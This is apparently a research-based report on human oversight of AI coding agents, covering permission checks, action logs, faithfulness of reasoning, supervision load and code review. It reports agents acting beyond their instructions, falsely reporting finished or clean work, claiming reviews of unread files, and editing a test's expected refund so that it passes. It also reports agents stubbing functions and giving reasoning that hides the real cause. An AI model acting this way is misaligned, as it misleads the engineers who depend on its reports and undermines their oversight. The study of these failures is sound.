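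Anthropic was also comparing people with its own product, in an announcement that it was making that product the default. The choice of commands matters a great deal, because automated checks are better at catching obviously dangerous commands than ones whose danger depends on what the user wanted. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported testing the check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the history of the code. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that automated checks did better when they had an explicit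 statement of what the user had permitted, which points to the same weakness.

In the earlier tests, the check stopped only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, so its high block rate doesn't seem to come from blocking everything. The experiment with testers has no comparable figure for people, so it can't show how many harmless commands the 143 cautious testers would also have refused.

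Even so, ordinary users clicking through prompts are unlikely to do better than the check on commands like these. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that conclusion but pointed out that 11% of the harmful actions would still have gone ahead. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. That advice depends on careful review, and the experiment shows that prompts seldom lead to it.

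### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from 93% in the earlier post. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The same users seem far more critical of plans than of permission prompts.

Approving 97% of prompts doesn't prove that users were careless. If one prompt in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. In its February study of how people use agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took in customers' own products were irreversible, so most prompts may deserve approval. Rejecting 39% of plans doesn't prove that users found faults in them, either. Some will have rejected a sound plan because they preferred a different approach, or because reading it made them realise what they had forgotten to ask for. Only an experiment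 with planted mistakes can show whether people catch the ones they should, and Anthropic planted mistakes in prompts but not in plans.

Still, there are good reasons to expect people to think harder about a plan than about a prompt. The engineer usually sees a plan before the work starts, while still thinking about the task, whereas prompts appear dozens of times during the work. A plan also describes what the agent intends to do in terms of the engineer's goal. An engineer who reads "Disable the Pay button after the first click" may wonder what happens if the connection drops, but would have to open a script called "migrate.sh" to find anything to question. And rejecting a plan gets the engineer a better one, while refusing a command may only delay the work.

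Many users have evidently decided that permission prompts aren't worth answering. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts switched off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Because these users no longer see many of the most routine prompts, the 97% approval rate for the rest is a little more worrying.

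The survey by Wu and colleagues also suggests that developers supervise agents better when they have something concrete to inspect. Those who were careful in reviewing code checked the agent's actions hardly more closely than others. But those who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without checking, including destructive commands and access to secret files. This is a correlation among self-reports, and developers who read diffs may simply be more careful.

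### When people refused more often

People did much better in an experiment with prompts in everyday language. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the user's request and 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

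Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. These participants, who had no technical background, refused unwanted actions more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands.

The prompts clearly described what the assistant would do and specified the data, the recipient or the amount of money involved. Participants judged them case by case. Only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, while 88% let it call the airport to confirm the flight. The session was also short, and participants should have refused more than a third of the prompts, so they had little chance to get into the habit of approving them.

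Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Yan's figures count letting an assistant call the airport without being asked as a failure to block it, though a person may be happy with the call, whereas nobody wants a dangerous command run on their computer. The 59.6% and the 13.6% therefore can't be compared directly, but Yan's result makes it hard to argue that people always click through permission prompts regardless of what they contain.

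Another group in Yan's experiment had help from a model that approved routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred ten actions, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly fewer than the people who had no help. Blocking all ten automatically would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions that the user needed.

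People can also be too suspicious of AI. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between two fixes for each of four real security flaws. AI models had written both fixes, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a person had written one of them and let them change their minds. Most participants ignored the labels, but some switched to the fix labelled as human, and a few said the label was the reason.

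That kind of distrust doesn't help anyone find mistakes, because the label didn't indicate which fix was better. Engineers will miss the double charge if they don't think of cutting the connection, whether they like or dislike AI-written code.

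## How can an engineer tell what an agent did and why?

Reviewers looking for silent defects and interpreters answering a colleague's questions both have to work out what the agent did from what it left behind. An agent usually leaves five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code difference (diff) | Which lines the agent added and removed | It omits commands, messages and deployments, and gives no reasons |
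| Action log | Which commands ran, in what order, and what they returned | It may be very long, and the agent may have cut a command's output short |
| Test results | That one version of the code passed certain tests | The tests may not cover the fault, or the agent may have changed them |
| Stated reasoning | What the agent wrote while working, which may suggest things to check | It may leave out the real cause of a decision |
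| Agent's summary | What the agent reports having done | It may be false, incomplete or about a different version |

Ordinary software produces the diff, the log and the test results, while the model writes the reasoning and the summary. The software's records are more reliable, but an agent can still influence them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." This log was accurate, but it showed only that the checker had run, not whether it had found errors. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

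Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Failure as a Process* that coding agents' failures typically begin within the first few steps and often stay hidden until recovery is no longer possible. The most important log entry may therefore be near the beginning, and an engineer who starts from the final error message may be looking at a late consequence of the original mistake.

Even a complete log doesn't establish that the work is acceptable. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring logs, but only 4 clearly described checks independent of the agent. Some systems may have checks that their documents don't mention.

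### Finding errors in an agent's log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find errors in action logs. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that browses the web and displays its steps as text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none found the right answer. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and some trusted the agent despite their doubts. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website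 and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Each display was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap.

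For the last study, the researchers built a new display that linked each checklist item to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary log and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
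| Average time when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

These averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The slight gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants rejected when they had the ordinary log. The new display helped participants find errors faster, but not more of them, and made them more confident when they missed one. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement, and the increase in misplaced confidence is also uncertain.

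The ticks on the checklist may explain some of that confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's log, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded meeting it. This made the agent's own claims look verified to participants. A tool that summarizes a coding agent's log could have the same effect if it doesn't check the claims independently.

### When the agent's report differs from its work

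In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 code repositories. A language model searched the conversations for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed episodes that the text didn't support, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

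In 22.6% of the episodes in which something went wrong, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by saying that something was finished or working when it wasn't. The only more common problems were violating an explicit instruction (38.3%) and misreading what the developer wanted (27.0%). These percentages are not shares of all sessions.

In most episodes (90.5%), developers lost only effort and trust. The conversations showed a resolution in 1,504 episodes, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. It corrected itself in only 3%, but the episodes were found by looking for developers' objections, which makes this result more likely.

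Problems became less frequent per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. This growth wasn't statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line tools, so some of it may come from developers moving to command-line agents, where misreporting was a larger share of the problems.

Tang and colleagues could count only the false reports that developers noticed. Yang and colleagues checked reports against the agents' records, whether or not anyone had complained. They sampled one report per session and found that 162 of 435 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. An unsupported claim may still be true. The sessions also came from developers who publish their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

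An agent can do mostly good work and still make a false claim in its report. In *SWE-chat* (2026), the collection Yang and colleagues sampled, a language model rated the success of 87.5% of sessions at 50 or higher. Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them, and found that 69% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes when the agent had made real edits and passed tests. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong branch for the pull request. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version.

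If an engineer had asked the first of these agents whether the tests had passed, it would have truthfully answered yes. It is more useful to ask which version the evidence is about and under what conditions anyone has tried that version.

Studies that compare pull request descriptions with the code find fewer problems. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a serious mismatch in 1.7% of 23,247 agent-written pull requests. They classified 432 faulty descriptions by hand, and the most common fault (45%) was claiming a change the agent hadn't made. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally match their edits.

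The gap between 1.7% and 37% probably reflects what each study checked. Gong and colleagues scored descriptions on simple features, such as whether the kinds of file they mentioned had changed. This caught only 55% of the mismatches that people had identified in a test sample. It also can't determine whether the code works as described. For example, "Prevents double charges" would match a change to the payment code even if customers could still be charged twice.

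Agents also overstate how thoroughly they have checked something, which matters to engineers who have one agent review another's work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues gave 12 models review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and used the logs to see which files they had read (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent read nothing from at least one file it was supposed to review. In 80% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so everyday rates may be lower.

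Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build and improve other agents. The record contradicted nine final reports that claimed the work was complete, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but an engineer short of time should probably check claims of success first.

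A model can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the agent's log and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them. With detailed guidance on what to look for, it found 87%, and about one in eleven of the claims it flagged was a false alarm.

### Does the stated reasoning give the real reason?

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An engineer who reads "this test is outdated, so I'll update it" may assume this is why the agent changed the test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful only if it identifies all the important causes of a decision and correctly describes how they combined. A chain of thought can be sensible and persuasive without meeting that standard.

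Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a misleading hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives an example in which the answer changes to match the hint, but the reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

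Failures like this are common. According to earlier research summarised in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models acknowledged their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. But models differ a lot. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study by Young of 12 open-weight models, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. In other work the paper cites, rewarding a model only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy.

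*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. This is mildly reassuring for long coding tasks, which an agent may be unable to do without working through the steps. But the review also describes models that keep "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer. The hint tests use questions with a definite answer, so they don't show how often a coding agent misstates its reasons.

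An engineer who needs to know what caused a decision can use the researchers' method. If an agent may have changed a test because its instruction file contains the line "never leave a test failing", the engineer can delete that line and run the task again several times. This is slow and usually unnecessary, because a colleague who asks why the code works a certain way mostly wants to know whether there is a good reason for it. If the agent wrote that the payment company requires a unique number for each order, the engineer can check that in the company's documentation. The requirement justifies the code even if something else led the agent to write it.

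### What happens when nobody can explain the code?

Reconstructing one change may take an hour. A team that accepts hundreds of changes and reconstructs few of them may end up with software that nobody can explain. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) distinguishes two parts of this problem, cognitive debt and intent debt. Both names are based on "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder.

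*Cognitive debt* is the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. In *Cognitive Tours* (2026), Storey writes that it leaves a team with no one who can confidently explain how the system works or predict what a change will do. *Intent debt* is the lack of written goals, limits and reasons from which people and agents can learn what the software is for.

At the online shop, the team has cognitive debt if nobody remembers how the unique order number prevents double charges. It has intent debt if nobody wrote down that customers may deliberately order the same thing twice. If someone later asks an agent to make payments safer, the agent might then block every repeated order, and the tests would pass unless one covered deliberate repeat orders.

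Storey argues that AI speeds up the loss of understanding because people may accept generated code without learning how it works. Inaccurate reports from agents can make this worse. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent's report often becomes the record that the next developer or agent relies on, so a false claim that the first reader misses may never be checked again.

There is less evidence for cognitive debt than the popularity of the term suggests. Storey's main example is a student team whose project stalled in its eighth week, when simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Student projects also stalled before AI, and there was no similar team working without AI for comparison.

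*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, 58 of them articles by practitioners. Many describe code that worked and passed its tests but that nobody on the team understood. The review doesn't estimate how common this is. It also isn't independent support for Storey's argument, because Storey is a co-author and many of the articles respond to a blog post by Storey.

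The best evidence that individuals learn less about code when they rely on AI is a controlled study by Alakmeh and colleagues, which the review summarises. Participants who let AI direct their work completed their tasks but were significantly worse at explaining what they had done and applying it elsewhere. The evidence on whether whole teams lose their shared understanding over months is still mostly anecdotal.

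Storey acknowledges that some developers doubt the loss matters, arguing that a team can reconstruct what it needs later and that managers have always relied on work they don't understand in detail. These arguments are reasonable for a prototype. They are less convincing for payment code, because the code shows what it does but not what the shop wanted it to do. A manager can also ask an employee about a decision made last year, but what an agent knew during a session is gone unless somebody saved it.

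### An agent reports that all tests pass

Suppose an engineer at the online shop asks an agent to simplify the refund code without changing what it does. The agent reports: "Refund code simplified. All 48 tests pass."

The report is true. In one of the tests, a customer buys two £10 items with a £5 discount code, pays £15 and returns one. The correct refund is £7.50, half of what the customer paid. The agent's new code ignores the discount and refunds £10, so the test failed. The agent then changed the test's expected refund to £10.

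| Evidence | What the engineer finds |
|---|---|
| Agent's summary | All 48 tests pass, with no mention of a changed test |
| Test results | 48 passes, the same as before the task |
| Diff | In a test file, £10.00 has replaced £7.50 |
| Action log | One test fails, the agent edits that test, and all 48 pass |
| Stated reasoning | "The expected value is outdated" |

The first sign of trouble is the changed expected result in the diff, because simplifying code shouldn't change any expected result. An engineer who skips the test files will miss it. The log also shows that the agent edited the test just after it had failed, although nobody had asked for a new refund rule.

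The agent could still be right, because the shop might have changed its refund policy and forgotten to update the test. The engineer reads the policy, which promises customers the price they paid. Then the engineer restores the original test and runs it on both versions of the code. The old version passes and the new one fails.

The engineer rejects the change and writes to the product manager, who decides what the shop's software should do and has never opened a test file:

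> "The new refund code isn't ready because it pays back too much when a customer has used a discount code, for example £10 instead of £7.50. It hasn't gone live, so no customer has received a wrong refund. The agent reported that all the tests passed, but it had changed the test that catches this mistake. I've put the test back and asked for a correction, which I'll check tomorrow. I also need a decision from you. If a customer gets a discount for buying two items and then returns one, do they keep the discount?"

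The message doesn't accuse the agent of hiding the mistake, because a single line of stated reasoning can't establish why the agent made the change. The diff and the log establish what it changed and when, and the engineer links to both in the pull request so others can check. When the product manager answers, the engineer writes the refund rule next to the test, so the next person or agent who wants to change the £7.50 will see the reason for it.

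## How many agents can one engineer supervise?

The engineer who traced the refund mistake through a diff, a log and an altered test was checking only one agent's work. An engineer with six agents has to do the same while the other five keep running, and two or three may need help at once. Researchers studying people who each operated several robots encountered this problem about twenty years ago and developed a formula for it.

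### Neglect time and interaction time

*Fan-out* is the number of robots, or agents, that one person can operate at the same time. It depends on two durations. *Neglect time* is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the person needs to get it working acceptably again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, then set out an equation linking fan-out to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction takes. The usual version is:

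fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent works well for 30 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of the engineer's time. During those 30 minutes, the engineer can attend to five other agents for 6 minutes each, so the fan-out is 30/6 + 1 = 6.

This works only if the agents need help one after another, with no gaps or overlaps. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a robot spends waiting. It may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another robot, or it may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Their formula becomes:

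fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent waits 4 minutes for the engineer, the fan-out falls to 30/(6 + 4) + 1 = 4. Cummings and Mitchell meant this as an upper limit rather than a prediction of what a particular person can manage.

Operators also need time to remember what a robot was doing and what it was supposed to do next. Cummings and Mitchell counted this as part of interaction time because they couldn't tell from mouse clicks when an operator had caught up. Catching up may be a large part of interaction time for engineers, who have to recall the purpose of a change and the corrections they have already asked for. The more agents an engineer supervises, the longer it has been since they last looked at any one of them.

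### Why delays grow

Agents need help at irregular intervals. Two may finish together, so one has to wait. Then none may need anything for ten minutes, and the engineer can't save that time for the next busy period.

A simple queueing model shows the effect. It assumes that the agents' running times average 30 minutes and the engineer's interventions average 6 minutes, that both vary randomly, and that the engineer deals with one agent at a time in the order their requests arrive.

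| Agents | Share of time the engineer is busy | Average wait for help | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 1 minute | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 4 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 9 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 16 minutes | 4.6 |
| 12 | over 99% | 36 minutes | 5.0 |

With four agents, the average wait is about 4 minutes, so queueing alone would account for the wait in the earlier example. With six agents, which the basic formula allows, only four are working at a typical moment. Going from six agents to twelve adds only one working agent and quadruples the wait, because the engineer has hardly any free time left by then and the extra agents mostly join the queue. However many agents there are, no more than five can be working on average, because each half hour of an agent's work takes 6 minutes of the engineer's time.

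Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies that found operators perform significantly worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time. In this model, the engineer passes that point with the fifth agent.

### Four simulated aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell tested their ideas on 12 people, most of them with military and piloting experience, who each supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft. The aircraft flew to their targets automatically, but participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, and most also had to give the commands to arm and fire. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 changes to the plan and one with 13.

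Aircraft waited mainly because participants hadn't noticed a problem. This caused an average wait of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when participants were busy with another aircraft. It accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, even when the total included the time participants spent working out what to do.

When the researchers put the delays into the formula, the predicted fan-out fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on how the computer helped. It fell by 36% even for participants whose system armed and fired automatically unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another group, whose display predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes to avoid them, became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed them. An engineer absorbed in perfecting one agent's plan could overlook the other agents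 in the same way.

Only three participants received each type of help, so the differences between the groups are weak evidence. Cummings and Mitchell also warned against applying their numbers to other kinds of work. Even in earlier simulations of unmanned aircraft, estimates of how many one person could control ranged from 1 to 12.

### Where the formula breaks down for coding agents

An agent's run time is easy to measure, but it can be longer than its neglect time, which ends when the work is no longer acceptable. A coding agent that has misread its task may keep editing files for another half hour. If the agent in the example usually goes wrong after 12 minutes, its fan-out is 12/6 + 1 = 3, even though it runs for 30 minutes. Zhao and colleagues found that coding agents' failures typically begin within the first few steps, so the gap between run time and neglect time may be large in runs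 that fail. An alert when the agent stops doesn't help the engineer catch the error sooner, and people busy with several tasks are also the most prone to complacency.

Interaction time also varies, because an agent that works longer usually produces more to review. Suppose the agent runs for 60 minutes instead of 30, and its change takes 12 minutes to review instead of 6. The fan-out is 60/12 + 1, which is still six. If the larger change takes 20 minutes to review because its parts affect one another, the fan-out falls to four. Longer runs therefore let an engineer supervise more agents only if review time grows more slowly than running time.

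The formula also leaves out the quality of supervision. An engineer who cuts each review from 6 minutes to 3 raises the fan-out from 6 to 11, regardless of what the engineer misses in the shorter reviews. A team that measures only how many agents each engineer runs will reward the shorter reviews. Something similar may have happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, where written comments became rarer as the load per reviewer doubled.

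Delays usually do less harm when supervising coding agents than they did in the aircraft experiment. An unmanned aircraft keeps flying while it waits and may enter a dangerous area, but a coding agent that has stopped to ask a question usually does no harm. An engineer who doesn't mind a half-hour delay can therefore run more agents than the 70% limit suggests, as long as constant switching doesn't make the reviews worse.

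To test the formula properly, researchers would need to measure how long coding agents work before their first mistake and how long engineers take to get back into a task and judge the result. They would also need to plant defects and compare how many of them engineers catch with two, four or eight agents running. The usage records from Anthropic and OpenAI show how long agents run and how many run at once, but not how well people supervise them. Engineers' complaints about fatigue and constant switching don't show how many agents are too many.

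### Fifty agents at Kiro

Some engineers run far more agents than the formula seems to allow. Doerrfeld (2026), in *One engineer, 50 agents*, interviewed Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, Amazon Web Services' agent-based tool for building software. Kam said one engineer on the team might run as many as 50 agents at once.

If each intervention took 6 minutes, each of the 50 agents would have to work acceptably for nearly five hours while the engineer helped the other 49 (49 × 6 = 294 minutes). If each agent needed help every half hour, the engineer could give it only about 37 seconds. The engineer is therefore unlikely to be supervising 50 separate jobs. The team's agents plan, write, review and fix code and open pull requests, so several may be working on the same change while the engineer looks only at the result. Fifty is also a maximum, and it comes from the head of a team that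 sells the tool.

Kam's engineers try to lengthen neglect time by dividing the work so that agents don't interfere with each other, and by writing down the team's conventions. Without this planning, Kam said, an agent produces something that suits its own task but is "not great for everyone else".

Other agents do some of the checking, and the team relies on being able to undo mistakes. Amazon calls a decision that is easy to reverse a "two-way door" and one that is hard to reverse a "one-way door". Kam's team encourages many small add-on apps, which are two-way doors, and takes more care over how Kiro handles memory, because users come to depend on it. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but a team can undo a mistake only after noticing it, and by then a defect like the double charge may have affected many customers.

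A new feature has no earlier version for tests to compare it with. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product that three engineers built from an empty repository with its coding agent, Codex. In five months they merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and the code grew to about a million lines. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests per day, which would leave more than two hours of an eight-hour day for each pull request. The number of finished changes may be a better guide to an engineer's load than the number of agents running, but it leaves out the size of the changes, which here averaged nearly 700 added lines.

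### How one engineer ported Bun in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that this took 11 days, with about 64 agents running at the peak. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

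At the peak, Sumner's 64 agents ran in four workflows of 16, so Sumner didn't supervise them individually. In these workflows, one agent wrote code, two looked for faults and another fixed them. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output for problems. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Early on, agents that shared a copy of the code used commands that interfered with one another's work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, agents got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with placeholders, and a new rule for the reviewing agents stopped this within hours. Each correction applied to many agents at once, so Sumner didn't need 64 times as much interaction time.

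Nobody could have read all of the million new lines in that time, so Sumner relied heavily on Bun's existing tests. They make over a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, the agents could run them unchanged on the new version. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor in the rewrite. Sumner merged the code after every test passed and after confirming that the tests were really running. Sumner also read a lot of the old and new code side by side and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two.

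Sumner later counted 19 known regressions (things that used to work but no longer did) and has since fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, one necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of released versions, so the feature worked in the developers' own builds but broke for some projects after release. Nineteen is few for such a large change, but it includes only the problems somebody noticed.

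In *I shipped Rust I can't write Rust*, Danjou objects that no one can review a million lines in a single pull request, and that a team whose tests pass may still not know what it has merged. Danjou's own team moved a much smaller program to Rust one command at a time and kept the old and new parts working together. Sumner considered porting Bun incrementally but decided against it, partly because it would have required a lot of temporary code.

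### GitHub's rebuild in 128 steps

GitHub took a more gradual approach when it moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. The migration produced more than 800,000 lines of code, according to *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that it took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, while GitHub continued to release new versions. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) reports that 15 agent sessions ran on separate branches for one part of the work.

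GitHub promoted this as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers that true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues built the connections to other software and helped with review. Even so, no one read all of the new code, which averaged more than 6,000 lines per pull request, about seven times the size of the payment feature.

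Here too, GitHub relied on existing tests for much of the checking. Downie notes that it ran its end-to-end tests, which test the software as a whole, on the new parts throughout the project. Replacing one part at a time also made failures easier to trace, since the fault was probably in the part that had just been replaced.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Bun and GitHub alongside recent rewrites by Shopify, X and Discord. Rewrites suit large numbers of agents because the old software provides a reference for most of what the new software should do. A shop that adds card payments for the first time has no such reference. If nobody has written a test for a dropped connection, even 64 agents would have no old version to compare their code against.

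Checking new software only against the old version also misses any faults they share. Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* describes how Cloudflare used agents to rewrite Next.js, a framework for building websites. An engineering manager there would leave agents five tasks to work on overnight. In the initial rewrite, the agents reproduced known security flaws from the original code, which such a check would not catch.

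## Which changes to tools and working practice improve oversight?

Jarred Sumner could leave 64 agents to rewrite Bun because a large set of existing tests checked much of their work. Most teams don't have that advantage and have to decide where to focus their reviewers' limited attention and which checks to leave to software. The table ranks the main remedies by the strength of the evidence that they help a team catch important errors. A remedy near the bottom may be a good idea that nobody has tested properly.

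| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated code reviewers | Tests on 1,800 past changes with known bugs | False alarms, and people who look only where the machine looked |
| 2 | Tests that make faults visible | A small experiment with code, and practitioners' experience | Somebody has to think of the cases |
| 3 | Making people commit to a judgement first | Controlled experiments, but none with code | Time and annoyance |
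| 4 | Sorting changes by risk | Company records without a fair comparison group | Faults in the changes nobody reads |
| 5 | Approving plans and irreversible steps | An experiment on time and preference, not missed errors | A good plan can lead to bad code |
| 6 | Planted faults, varied reliability and manual work | Laboratory results from other tasks | Staff time and a degree of surveillance |

### Automated code reviewers

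*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of AI code reviewers. "Lights-off" means that AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human supervision. The researchers searched the history of 98 open-source projects for bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, then traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught the bug before the merge in half of the resulting 1,000 tasks and missed it in the other half. The AI reviewers received the original pull request without being told that it contained a bug.

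The top five comments from the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. A model released five months earlier had found 47.7%, so these figures will soon be out of date. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from a large company's private code, partly because fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines. The reviewers also did worse on changes that were large or mixed several kinds of files. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms.

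Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The 50% results from how the researchers chose the tasks. To calculate the 82.1%, they assume that people would still catch every bug they originally caught if they had read the AI's comments first.

A controlled experiment that the benchmark paper cites gives some reason to doubt this. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small programs with planted problems. The developers did some reviews unaided and started others from a review by GPT-4. With GPT-4's help, they reported more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. They kept 89% of GPT-4's findings and mostly looked at the parts of the code it had flagged.

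In a third condition, developers received a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI. Even then they saved no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They also still concentrated on the places the review mentioned. A current model would find more serious problems than GPT-4 did, but it may not remove these two effects.

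A team could have the human reviewer finish before reading the AI's comments. Developers may not like this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers mostly preferred to have the AI's review up front, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

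### When two checkers miss the same errors

A second checker's overall success rate is a poor guide to how much it adds to the first. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 defects, and each of two checkers would find 70 working alone. If their misses are unrelated, the second finds 21 of the 30 that the first missed, and 9 get through. If the second has similar weaknesses and finds only 6 of those 30, 24 get through. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, people added very little to the automated check.

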